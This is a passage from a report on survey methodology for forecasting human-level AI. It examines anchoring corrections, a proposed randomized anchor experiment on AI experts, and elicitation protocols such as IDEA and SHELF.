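The same idea can be applied to AI dates, with each date expressed as a number of years from now. Suppose that the survey team gives each respondent a randomly chosen anchor and that everyone answers according to

$$\log(\text{answer}) = (1-w)\,\log(\text{own belief}) + w\,\log(\text{anchor})$$

This is the weighted average from earlier in the report, but on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms suit AI timelines because the answers range from a few years to several centuries, so comparing them by ratio makes more sense than by difference. On this scale, 10 and 40 years are equally far from 20.

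The team would then plot the logarithm of each answer against the logarithm of its anchor and fit a straight line. The slope estimates *w*. The intercept estimates (1 − *w*) times the average log belief, so dividing it by (1 − *w*) estimates that average.

For example, suppose that everyone believes HLMI is 20 years away and that *w* is 0.3. Half of the respondents get a low anchor and half get a high one:

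| Anchors | Answers | Geometric mean of the answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 years | 16.2 and 24.6 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 20 and 80 years | 20 and 30.3 years | 24.6 years | 20 years |

Averaging estimates on a logarithmic scale gives their geometric mean. With anchors of 10 and 40 years, the two errors cancel and the average needs no correction. With anchors of 20 and 80 years, the average is almost five years too late. The slope is still (log 30.3 − log 20)/(log 80 − log 20) = 0.3. In natural logarithms, the intercept is 2.10, and dividing the intercept by 0.7 gives 3.00, the logarithm of 20.

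Varying an anchor at random stops everyone from being pulled towards the same number, but it doesn't remove the bias by itself, because the answers still move towards the centre of whatever range the designers chose. It does let the team estimate how far the anchors pull the answers.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that everyone gives the anchor the same weight, *w*, but it also works if *w* varies between people in a way unrelated to the dates they expect. It fails if people who expect HLMI later also give the anchor more weight. Suppose half of the experts expect HLMI in 10 years and have a *w* of 0.1, while the other half expect it in 40 years and have a *w* of 0.5. The average log belief corresponds to 20 years, but the correction gives 16.4, because the late group's answers reflect their beliefs less and a single average *w* doesn't account for this.

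Some evidence suggests that the weight people give an anchor varies. Among the Spanish respondents who found the hypothetical choice hard to imagine, starting at 50% instead of 25% raised the answers of people without a degree by about 16 percentage points, but those of graduates by only about 4. Most other characteristics that Burone and Leitner examined made no clear difference. AI experts who have thought a lot about timelines may both follow anchors less and expect HLMI sooner, a combination that would cause trouble.

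The correction also assumes that *w* stays the same however extreme the anchor is. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* tests this. One experiment asked Israelis how likely a recession was, after they considered one of 51 percentages between 0% and 100%. The average estimate was about 43% for all anchors from 0% to 40%, and estimates followed the anchor most closely between 40% and 55%. Another experiment used 49 anchors for the average household's yearly giving to charity. On a logarithmic scale, estimates rose in a straight line with anchors between 50 and 20,000 shekels. Beyond 20,000 they levelled off and in places fell, as if people had rejected the number and moved away from it. An AI survey that used anchors of one year and 500 years might find almost no effect, and its designers might wrongly conclude that more believable anchors wouldn't affect experts either.

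Experiments that included a group shown no anchor can test the whole method. If the correction works, the result from the anchored groups should match that from the unanchored group. Three experiments have the necessary figures: Jacowitz and Kahneman's question about the Mississippi, an earlier round of the charity experiment with anchors of 120 and 12,000 shekels, and the hotel-price histograms of Holm and colleagues.

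| Quantity | Group without an anchor | Geometric mean of the anchored groups | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi | 800 miles | 670 miles | 1,150 miles |
| Average household donation | 300 shekels | 370 shekels | 160 shekels |
| Price of a hotel room | $363 | $376 | $399 |

The correction made the estimate worse in all three cases, seemingly for the same reason: the anchor closer to the unanchored answer, as a ratio, had the greater weight. The comparison is rough, because the hotel figures are averages in dollars, not logarithms, and everyone in that experiment saw the same price scale. For the Mississippi, 2,000 miles is 2.5 times the unanchored answer and had a weight of 0.69, while 70 miles is about an eleventh of it and had a weight of 0.40. For donations, the low anchor was close and had a weight of 0.80, while the high anchor was 40 times too large and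 had a weight of 0.32. A correction that uses one weight for both anchors adjusts too much for the distant one and overshoots.

Burone and Leitner know of only one earlier study that offered a model for correcting starting-point bias. That study, Liou (2015), rearranged Herriges and Shogren's equation to calculate people's original values from their stated ones. Burone and Leitner argue that even if the equation is right, the earlier questions may have changed people's answers in other ways, for example by teaching them something about the choice. The corrected value would then leave out the effect of the starting number but still include the other effects of those questions, so it would not be what people would have said without them.

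For AI surveys, this suggests using random anchors mainly to measure how strongly they pull estimates, and relying on the correction as little as possible. If the anchors lie at equal ratios above and below the median of an unanchored group, such as 10 and 40 years around a median of 20, their effects should roughly cancel. The correction is then close to zero, so errors in the model behind it matter less. But finding that median requires asking one group a blank question, and if everyone can be asked a blank question, that is a better way to get the headline date than correcting anchored answers. Random anchors are more useful when the question has to include a number. In the fixed-years format, for instance, each respondent could get different time spans, centred on the likely median.

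### A direct test on AI experts

The missing experiment would show AI experts a randomly chosen year and then ask when they expect HLMI. The 2023 ESPAI is a good starting point for choosing the years. Its respondents gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, with a 15th percentile of 7 years and an 85th percentile of 50. Anchors of 7 and 50 years are believable, far apart, and differ from the median by similar factors (about 2.9 and 2.5). In a 2026 survey, they would be the years 2033 and 2076.

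Those years also match two published forecasts of human-level AI: the Metaculus median in early 2026, and the date from the people who answered for a second time in 2019. The survey team could therefore compare an arbitrary anchor with an informative one without inventing a forecast. It would assign experts at random to five groups:

| Group | What they see before the HLMI question |
|---|---|
| No anchor | Nothing |
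| Random, early | 2033, chosen by a digit of their phone number |
| Random, late | 2076, chosen by a digit of their phone number |
| Published, early | 2033, described as a published forecast |
| Published, late | 2076, described as a published forecast |

People in the random groups would type in the last digit of a phone number. The page would turn the digit into a year and explain that nothing else had determined the year. To keep assignment random, even and odd digits could mean 2033 and 2076 for half of these respondents and the reverse for the other half. Each page would show only one year. The published groups wouldn't see who made the forecast, since naming the sources would make the forecasts differ in credibility as well as date. Everyone in the four anchored groups would then say whether HLMI will come before or after the year they were shown. Finally, all five groups would type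 the number of years until they think HLMI will be 50% likely, or tick a box for "never".

As in the earlier experiment on language models, the gap between the two groups given random anchors is the anchoring effect, and any additional gap between the groups given published forecasts comes from respondents treating the forecast as evidence. The group without an anchor shows whether early and late anchors shift estimates by the same amount. It can also be used to check the correction that failed in the three experiments above.

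To work out how many people the survey needs, the team has to know how much experts' answers vary. On a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart. The natural logarithm of 50/7 is 1.97, so the standard deviation of the log answers is about 1.97/2.07, or 0.95. The usual formula for comparing two groups, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

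$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to be detected. To detect a 25% shift, such as 20 years in one group and 25 in the other, δ is log 1.25, or 0.223. The result is about 285 people per group.

With anchors of 7 and 50 years, a 25% shift corresponds to a *w* of 0.11. This is less than the 0.14 from the redwood question with openly random numbers, although that weight was calculated from answers in feet rather than their logarithms. If *w* were 0.3, as in the worked example, the late group's answers would be 80% higher than the early group's, and about 40 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A small pilot could therefore find a strong effect, but it couldn't rule out a modest one.

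Five groups of 285 would require 1,425 experts. The 2023 ESPAI received 2,778 responses from around 20,000 invited researchers, so a separate survey with the same 15% response rate would need about 9,500 invitations. Paying each respondent $50, as the ESPAI has done, would cost roughly $71,000. Adding the experiment to the ESPAI would be cheaper but would use about half of a round's respondents.

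Testing whether a published forecast shifts answers more than a random year would take more people, because it means comparing two differences between groups. With 285 people per group, the survey could reliably detect an additional shift of about 37%. Detecting an additional shift of 25% would take 570 per group, or 2,280 people in the four anchored groups alone. If money were short, it would be best to keep the two random-year groups and the group without an anchor.

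The survey team should decide in advance how to handle very late dates and people who answer "never". A test that compares the rank order of the answers can include both, and needs about 300 people per group instead of 285. The team should also run a pilot with blank questions, because expected dates have moved since 2023 and poorly chosen anchors may have little effect. In the first recession experiment in *ABCD*, anchors of 5% and 40% were both below what people already believed, and shifted their estimates by only 3.5 percentage points. Anchors of 10% and 80%, which the researchers chose after seeing those results, shifted estimates by 16 points.

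Researchers would need to tell the participating experts afterwards that the year was arbitrary, and should leave the anchored answers out when calculating the survey's headline date. The anchor may still affect the experts' later answers. When the Israeli respondents answered again an average of nine days later, without seeing an anchor, the effect of the first one on their recession estimates had shrunk from 16 points to 5. A panel that questions the same experts every few months should probably recruit other people for the experiment.

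If a random year moved respondents' dates, survey designers would have reason to distrust any year in a question, and blank questions or randomly varied time spans would be worth the extra work. If only the published forecasts moved the dates, designers could worry less about the time spans in their questions and more about the forecasts that respondents had read.

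## Splitting the estimate into several questions

A blank question doesn't show the respondent any of the survey designer's numbers, but her own first answer can still anchor her. If she gives "20 years" as her best guess for HLMI, that figure may keep her earliest and latest plausible estimates too close to 20 years, or determine her answer to a later question about probabilities. Survey designers can ask about the same belief in several steps so that no single answer determines the rest. This takes more of the respondent's time, and there is less evidence that it improves forecasts than its popularity suggests.

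### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

The IDEA protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with decisions about biosecurity. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 experts, who answer privately both before and after a discussion. A question about a quantity has four steps. For HLMI, an expert's answers might be:

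1. Realistically, what is the smallest number of years it could take? (10)
2. Realistically, what is the largest number of years it could take? (35)
3. What is your best guess? (20)
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? (50%)

Experts give the limits first so that they think about evidence for extreme outcomes before they have a best guess to anchor on. Hemming and colleagues also hold back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on the figures in it, even irrelevant ones.

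Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the limits, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the level wanted, the new limits are

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

The straight-line rule gives the expert an 80% range of 4 to 44 years. It suits AI forecasts poorly because they have a long tail of late dates. Her answers fit the gamma curve from the earlier examples, on which the middle 80% runs from 5 to 53 years, so the rule cuts nine years off the late end. Hemming and colleagues use the rule mainly to draw comparable graphs for the discussion, and they let experts correct the result afterwards, but a survey of AI dates would do better to fit a curve.

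The protocol also doesn't define "best guess", so an AI survey should replace the third question with one about the year by which HLMI is 50% likely. For the probability of an event, such as HLMI within 20 years, IDEA has only three steps (lowest, highest and best guess), because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their average was 10.16 before discussion and 0.32 afterwards, and the true figure was 0.14. The first average was so high because of one expert. All the others started at 0.50 or below, so the median would have been fairly close even without the discussion.

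### Limits, median, quartiles

The Sheffield framework, SHELF, also starts with limits but then asks experts to divide the range into equally likely parts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, who developed it with Jeremy Oakley, describes the sequence. Applied to HLMI, it would go like this:

1. The expert writes down an earliest and a latest year, such that she would be very surprised if HLMI arrived outside them.
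2. The facilitator challenges the limits. If the latest year is 2090, suppose that someone reports HLMI arriving in 2092. If she would suspect a mistake in the report, the limit stands. If she would believe it, she should choose a later year.
3. She gives her median, the year that HLMI is equally likely to come before or after.
4. She gives her quartiles. The lower one splits the time before the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper one does the same for the time after it.

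An expert whose beliefs follow the curve above would give a median of about 20 years and quartiles of about 10 and 35.

Asking for quartiles spares the expert from judging small probabilities, which people do poorly. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how long a taxi journey might take if it normally took 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but if AI researchers also treat "90% likely" as loosely meaning "almost sure", the late end of the ESPAI's curves deserves little trust. Quartiles can also be biased, because they mark the ends of a 50% range, and Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 50% ranges were too wide, while their 70% ranges were about right and their 90% ranges too narrow.

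O'Hagan argues that the two limits act as anchors on either side of the median, so their effects should roughly cancel. For AI dates, this depends on whether experts think about time in ratios or differences. Suppose an expert sets limits of 5 and 100 years, would give a median of 20 without anchoring, and gives each limit a weight of 0.1. If she thinks in differences, she answers 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 26.5, which is more than six years later. If she thinks in ratios, the same weights on a logarithmic scale give 20.5, so the anchors nearly cancel.

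Another step in SHELF seems risky for AI dates. After the experts write down their limits, the facilitator establishes the lowest and highest in the group, and everyone considers whether to widen their own range. This catches possibilities that some people overlooked, but it also gives the whole group the same two numbers. If one person wrote "500 years", everyone would see that number just before choosing their medians.

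Experts who think HLMI may never be feasible cannot give an upper limit for its arrival. A facilitator could first ask for the chance of "never" and then ask the other questions on the assumption that HLMI does arrive. If an expert says 10% for "never" and then gives a median of 20 years, her overall chance of HLMI reaches 50% when the chance in her second set of answers reaches 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. On the curve from those answers, that is about 23 years away.

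SHELF is slow. In a workshop that O'Hagan ran on long-term illness among older people in Britain, five experts spent the morning on training, practice and a review of the evidence, and began estimating the quantity at 14:15. He says a workshop needs an experienced facilitator, although according to the SHELF website an untrained one should do a competent job by following the documents. A survey of thousands of researchers can't use the full procedure, but it could ask its questions in the same order.

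### Does the order matter?

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order directly. In three experiments, 550 Canadians and Americans answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. A random half gave a best guess first, then a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence in the range. The other half gave the best guess last. These are the averages, in percentage points:

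| Experiment | Error, best guess first | Error, best guess last | Width of range, best guess first | Width of range, best guess last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 22.1 | 20.5 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| 1b | 21.6 | 19.7 | 43.6 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 38.6 | 41.9 |

Each experiment used three types of question, and only one of the nine resulting tests of accuracy was statistically significant. Mandel and colleagues conclude that people should be sceptical of the method, which is a little harsher than their data warrant. Best guesses were more accurate in all nine comparisons when the range came first, and the pooled effect of 0.285 standard deviations has a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.12 to 0.45). Giving the range first probably helps, but it reduced the average error by only 7% to 9%, and Mandel and colleagues doubt that this justifies three additional questions. A survey that needs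 the range anyway can ask for it first without adding any questions.

The widths of the ranges are evidence against anchoring as the cause of overconfidence. If people started from their best guess and adjusted too little, their ranges should have been narrower when they gave the best guess first, but there was no consistent difference. The order also didn't affect how often the ranges contained the truth (between 60% and 68% of the time, after rescaling to 80%). Soll and Klayman (2004) had found the same, while Block and Harper (1991) found that writing down the best guess first made people's ranges better calibrated.

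These experiments provide little evidence about protection from outside numbers, because no participant saw an anchor like 2047 beforehand. They all answered with sliders that started at the lowest value, though, which may have lowered all the answers regardless of the order. The participants also weren't experts, and they gave percentages, which can't range over centuries as dates can.

Other parts of these procedures have somewhat better support. According to Hu and Simmons (2023), Soll and Klayman found that asking for the lower and upper limits separately slightly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for them together, which they attributed to people searching their knowledge twice. IDEA's confidence question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), in which 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other experts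 estimated quantities such as infection rates. Their ranges, rescaled to 80% confidence, contained the truth 68% of the time. Experts who stated their own confidence were less overconfident than those who gave a range at an assigned confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.04 to 1.18. This supports asking the fourth question but not asking for the limits first, since both formats included limits.

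*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a forecasting test. Seventy-six people predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the predictions after the events. But everyone used the four steps, so the study shows that the protocol is practical for forecasts, but not what the order of the steps contributes.

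The order of the thresholds in a fixed-years question may matter more. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his courses for the chances that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. They answered one question before seeing the other. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities for both, and this held in all ten courses apart from one reversal on one question. By analogy, asking first about HLMI within 40 years should produce later dates than asking first about 10 years. If ESPAI respondents read the spans from shortest to longest, this effect would make the fixed-years dates earlier, so it can't explain why they are later. A survey team could measure the effect by reversing the order for a random half of the respondents.

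A survey can also avoid asking for direct estimates. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices, and a computer works out the range of values still consistent with them. In four experiments, including a forecasting task, this greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses than direct estimates did. For HLMI, a program might ask which of two years is closer to the right answer, then repeat the question with other years. Each pair would introduce new possible anchors, so the program should draw the years at random.

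### Asking for a date and then a probability

No ESPAI respondent has to face the conflict between the two question formats, but a survey could put it to each person. Suppose an expert says that HLMI will be 50% likely in 20 years. Several questions later, the survey asks for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and she says 30%. (These match the two groups' medians in Adamczewski's data.)

The survey then shows her the two answers, with a note that they can't both be right, and lets her change either or both. Her final date depends on what she decides. The dates below assume that she answers in 2026 and that her beliefs follow a gamma curve with the same shape as before.

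| Decision | Chance within 20 years | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the date | 50% | 2046 |
| Meet halfway | 40% | 2051 |
| Keep the probability | 30% | 2059 |

A good survey wouldn't suggest any of these, because a figure such as 40% would become another anchor. It could help her choose by also asking whether she would rather win a prize if HLMI arrives within 20 years or if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the coin, 20 years is too early to be her median. It might also help to mention both possibilities in the probability question, as in "How likely is HLMI to be feasible within 20 years, rather than not?" Williams and Mandel (2007) found that people judged probabilities more accurately when questions were worded this way.

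Reconciliation can reveal a misreading. The expert may realise that she read "50% likely in 20 years" as "likely to take at least 20 years", or that she gave the 30% while thinking about when companies would adopt the machines. It can also show which answer she is prepared to defend. If most experts kept their probabilities and moved their dates, that would be a reason to give the fixed-years format more weight. The choice of format is unsettled in other fields too. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* lists fixed values versus fixed probabilities under "conflicting evidence".

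Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. An expert who has read that HLMI will arrive in 2047 may give a date and a probability that agree only because she took both from that forecast. She may also remember the date she gave first and answer "50%" to match it, in which case the survey finds no conflict because she anchored on her own answer. And an expert who settles a conflict by choosing a value halfway between her two answers may only be trying to finish the questionnaire.

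Randomising the order would expose some of this. Half of the experts would start with the date and half with the probability. Suppose the two groups' first answers imply medians of 20 and 33 years, and the medians are 26 and 27 after the experts reconcile their answers. The starting format would then have almost no effect on the final estimates. If the medians were still 21 and 31, most people would have kept their first answer and adjusted the other one to fit. Even if the medians converged, both groups could share an error that neither format reveals.

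In a related technique, the analyst removes the inconsistency instead of the respondent. If someone gives a 30% chance that HLMI arrives within 20 years and a 60% chance that it doesn't, the analyst scales the two up to total 100%, giving 33% and 67%. Mandel and colleagues report that an adjustment of this general kind, applied to sets of four related probabilities, improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations in a 2018 study. Researchers have also improved group forecasts by giving more weight to people whose initial answers were more consistent. Those tasks had known answers, though, and the technique works on probabilities that must obey simple rules, whereas turning a date and a probability into one curve requires an assumption about its shape.

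### Dividing HLMI into parts

An expert who finds it hard to date HLMI as a whole may have clearer views about its parts. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from wider changes in society. HLMI concerns only capability, which a survey could divide further. An expert might give these chances for the next 20 years:

- Machines can do all research and other mental work: 70%.
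- If so, they can also do all physical work: 60%.
- If both are true, they can do all of it more cheaply than people: 70%.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. The questions need the word "if" because progress in one part usually makes progress in the others more likely. Mandel and colleagues cite Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), who found that asking for conditional probabilities like these gave more accurate results than asking directly. SHELF has an "extension method" for the same purpose, which O'Hagan describes in *SHELF* as judging one quantity by conditioning on another.

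Dates need the same care. If a survey asks when each part will be 50% likely and takes the latest answer, the result is too early unless the parts always arrive together. Suppose all three parts have a median of 20 years. If they are perfectly linked, HLMI's median is also 20 years. If they are independent, the chance of having all three within 20 years is 0.5³, or 12.5%. HLMI then becomes 50% likely only when each part is 79% likely, which takes about 39 years on the usual curve. An expert's view of how closely the parts are linked can therefore matter as much as the dates she gives for them.

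People often defend this approach by saying that errors in the parts cancel out. That depends on how the parts combine and on whether the errors are related. Compare the three chances above with an expert who thinks in stages: 10 years for mental work, another 6 for physical work and another 4 for costs to fall, which makes 20. Suppose that each figure is typically off by 10%:

| Errors in the parts | Error in the total when stages are added | Error in the total when chances are multiplied |
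|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | about 6% | about 17% |
| All too low | 10% | 27% |

Unrelated errors partly cancel in both columns, but the total is more accurate than its parts only in the sum. For the product, splitting the question is worthwhile only if the expert's direct estimate would have been off by more than 17%. Errors that all go the same way don't cancel, and in the product they compound.

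Anchoring tends to produce related errors, so an expert who has just read a short timeline may shorten all three stages. Splitting the question can also reverse the direction of the error. Suppose she gives even odds a weight of 0.3 whenever she states a probability. Her direct estimate for HLMI within 20 years then rises from 29% to 36%. If she is asked about the three parts instead, she says 64%, 57% and 64%, which multiply to 23%, less than the original 29%.

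### How a longer list changes the total

Splitting a question into more parts can affect the answer even when the split adds no information. In O'Hagan's most recent course, participants gave probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One version ended with the category "less than 60", which got an average of 7.7%. The other split this category into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50", which together got 10.4%. O'Hagan calls his sample small, but the result fits an older one. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers merged several reasons into "all other problems", people assigned more probability to the reasons still on the list.

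The likely cause is that people spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance that HLMI will arrive after 2060, but her answers give a weight of 0.3 to an even spread. If "after 2060" is one of four periods, she assigns it 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 25%, or 21.5%. If the survey splits "after 2060" into three periods, making six in all, an even spread would put 50% there, and her answers for the three add up to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. SHELF's alternative "roulette" method, in which experts place counters in about ten bins, may have this problem, which is one reason O'Hagan prefers quartiles.

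Splitting the estimate by route to HLMI has the same effect as splitting it into these periods. Someone who considers larger language models, simulated brains and an undiscovered method separately will probably give a higher total probability than someone who considers "any method".

Listing more necessary steps has the opposite effect, because each one multiplies the total by a number below 1 and people seldom write a number as high as 99%. Suppose HLMI needs ten steps and an expert is really 99% sure of each. The chance of all ten is about 90%. If she writes 95% each time because it feels close enough, the result is about 60%. A forecaster can therefore make HLMI look unlikely by listing more obstacles, or likely by listing more routes, even if each number looks reasonable.

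Survey designers can limit the damage by also asking for a direct estimate, which a random half of the experts give before the parts and the rest give after. If an expert's direct and combined answers differ, she can reconcile them as she would a date and a probability. The designers could also vary the number of parts. The ESPAI asks about occupations before it asks about FAOL, which shows that a survey can introduce parts without combining them or testing how they affect the answer.

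### Arguing against the number, warnings and payment

All of these methods change the questions. It is easier to keep the question and ask the respondent to argue against the number she has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this outside the laboratory with experts who estimated the price of a car. The experts first saw a high or a low value, and some of them listed arguments against it before giving their own estimate, which reduced the anchoring effect. This study is more directly relevant than most of the evidence above, because the participants were experts and the anchor came from somebody else.

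In their second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of the arguments were additive, meaning that the arguments pull the estimate the other way without removing the anchor's effect. If seeing 2033 moves an expert's date six years earlier and listing reasons against 2033 moves it four years later, she ends up two years too early. If she is good at thinking of obstacles and they move her date ten years later, she ends up four years too late. Nobody can tell from her answer which has happened.

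The technique also works on a person's own first number. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people make an estimate, imagine it was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without these steps. An expert who first said 2046 might say 2058 the second time, and the survey would use 2052. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't require assuming which of her answers is better.

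Just warning people about anchoring is much less promising. The healthcare protocol lists bias warnings and training under "conflicting evidence" and avoiding unnecessary anchors under "consistent support". An expert who is warned that 2033 may have influenced her still doesn't know in which direction or by how much, so she has to guess at a correction. Long-standing LessWrong members were familiar with anchoring, but it still affected their estimates of a redwood's height. Mussweiler and colleagues had people argue against a particular number, and they didn't test whether people who had learned the general strategy would use it unprompted.

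Payment for accuracy had mixed results in the earlier experiments, and it isn't practical for HLMI dates. Survey teams could instead pay for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year and hope that the extra care carries over. They shouldn't pay for consistency between a date and a probability, since the easiest way to earn the money would be to remember the first answer. Mandel and colleagues paid participants the same however well they did, so their suggestion that incentives might make the range-first order more effective is still a guess.

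The table compares the methods. "Burden" means the extra work for one respondent on one question.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Test on AI forecasts | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range before best guess (IDEA) | Anchoring on one's own best guess | Small gain in accuracy, no effect on width | None known | Three more answers, plus a second round in the full protocol |
| Limits, median, quartiles (SHELF) | Overconfidence and anchoring on a single value | Mostly reasoning and small experiments | None known | A few more answers, or up to a day for a workshop |
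| Date and probability, then reconciliation | Dependence on one question format | Good for mathematical adjustment of probabilities, little for revision by the respondent | Formats compared between people only | One more answer and a revision |
| Dividing into parts | Vague overall impressions | Some support for conditional questions, but the list itself can bias the total | No controlled comparison known | One answer per part |
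| Considering the opposite | Thinking only of facts that fit the number | Moderate, including a study of experts | None known | A few written reasons |
| Warnings | Unawareness of the anchor | Conflicting | None known | Almost none |
| Payment for accuracy | Too little effort | Mixed | None known for HLMI dates | None for the respondent, but costly for the survey |
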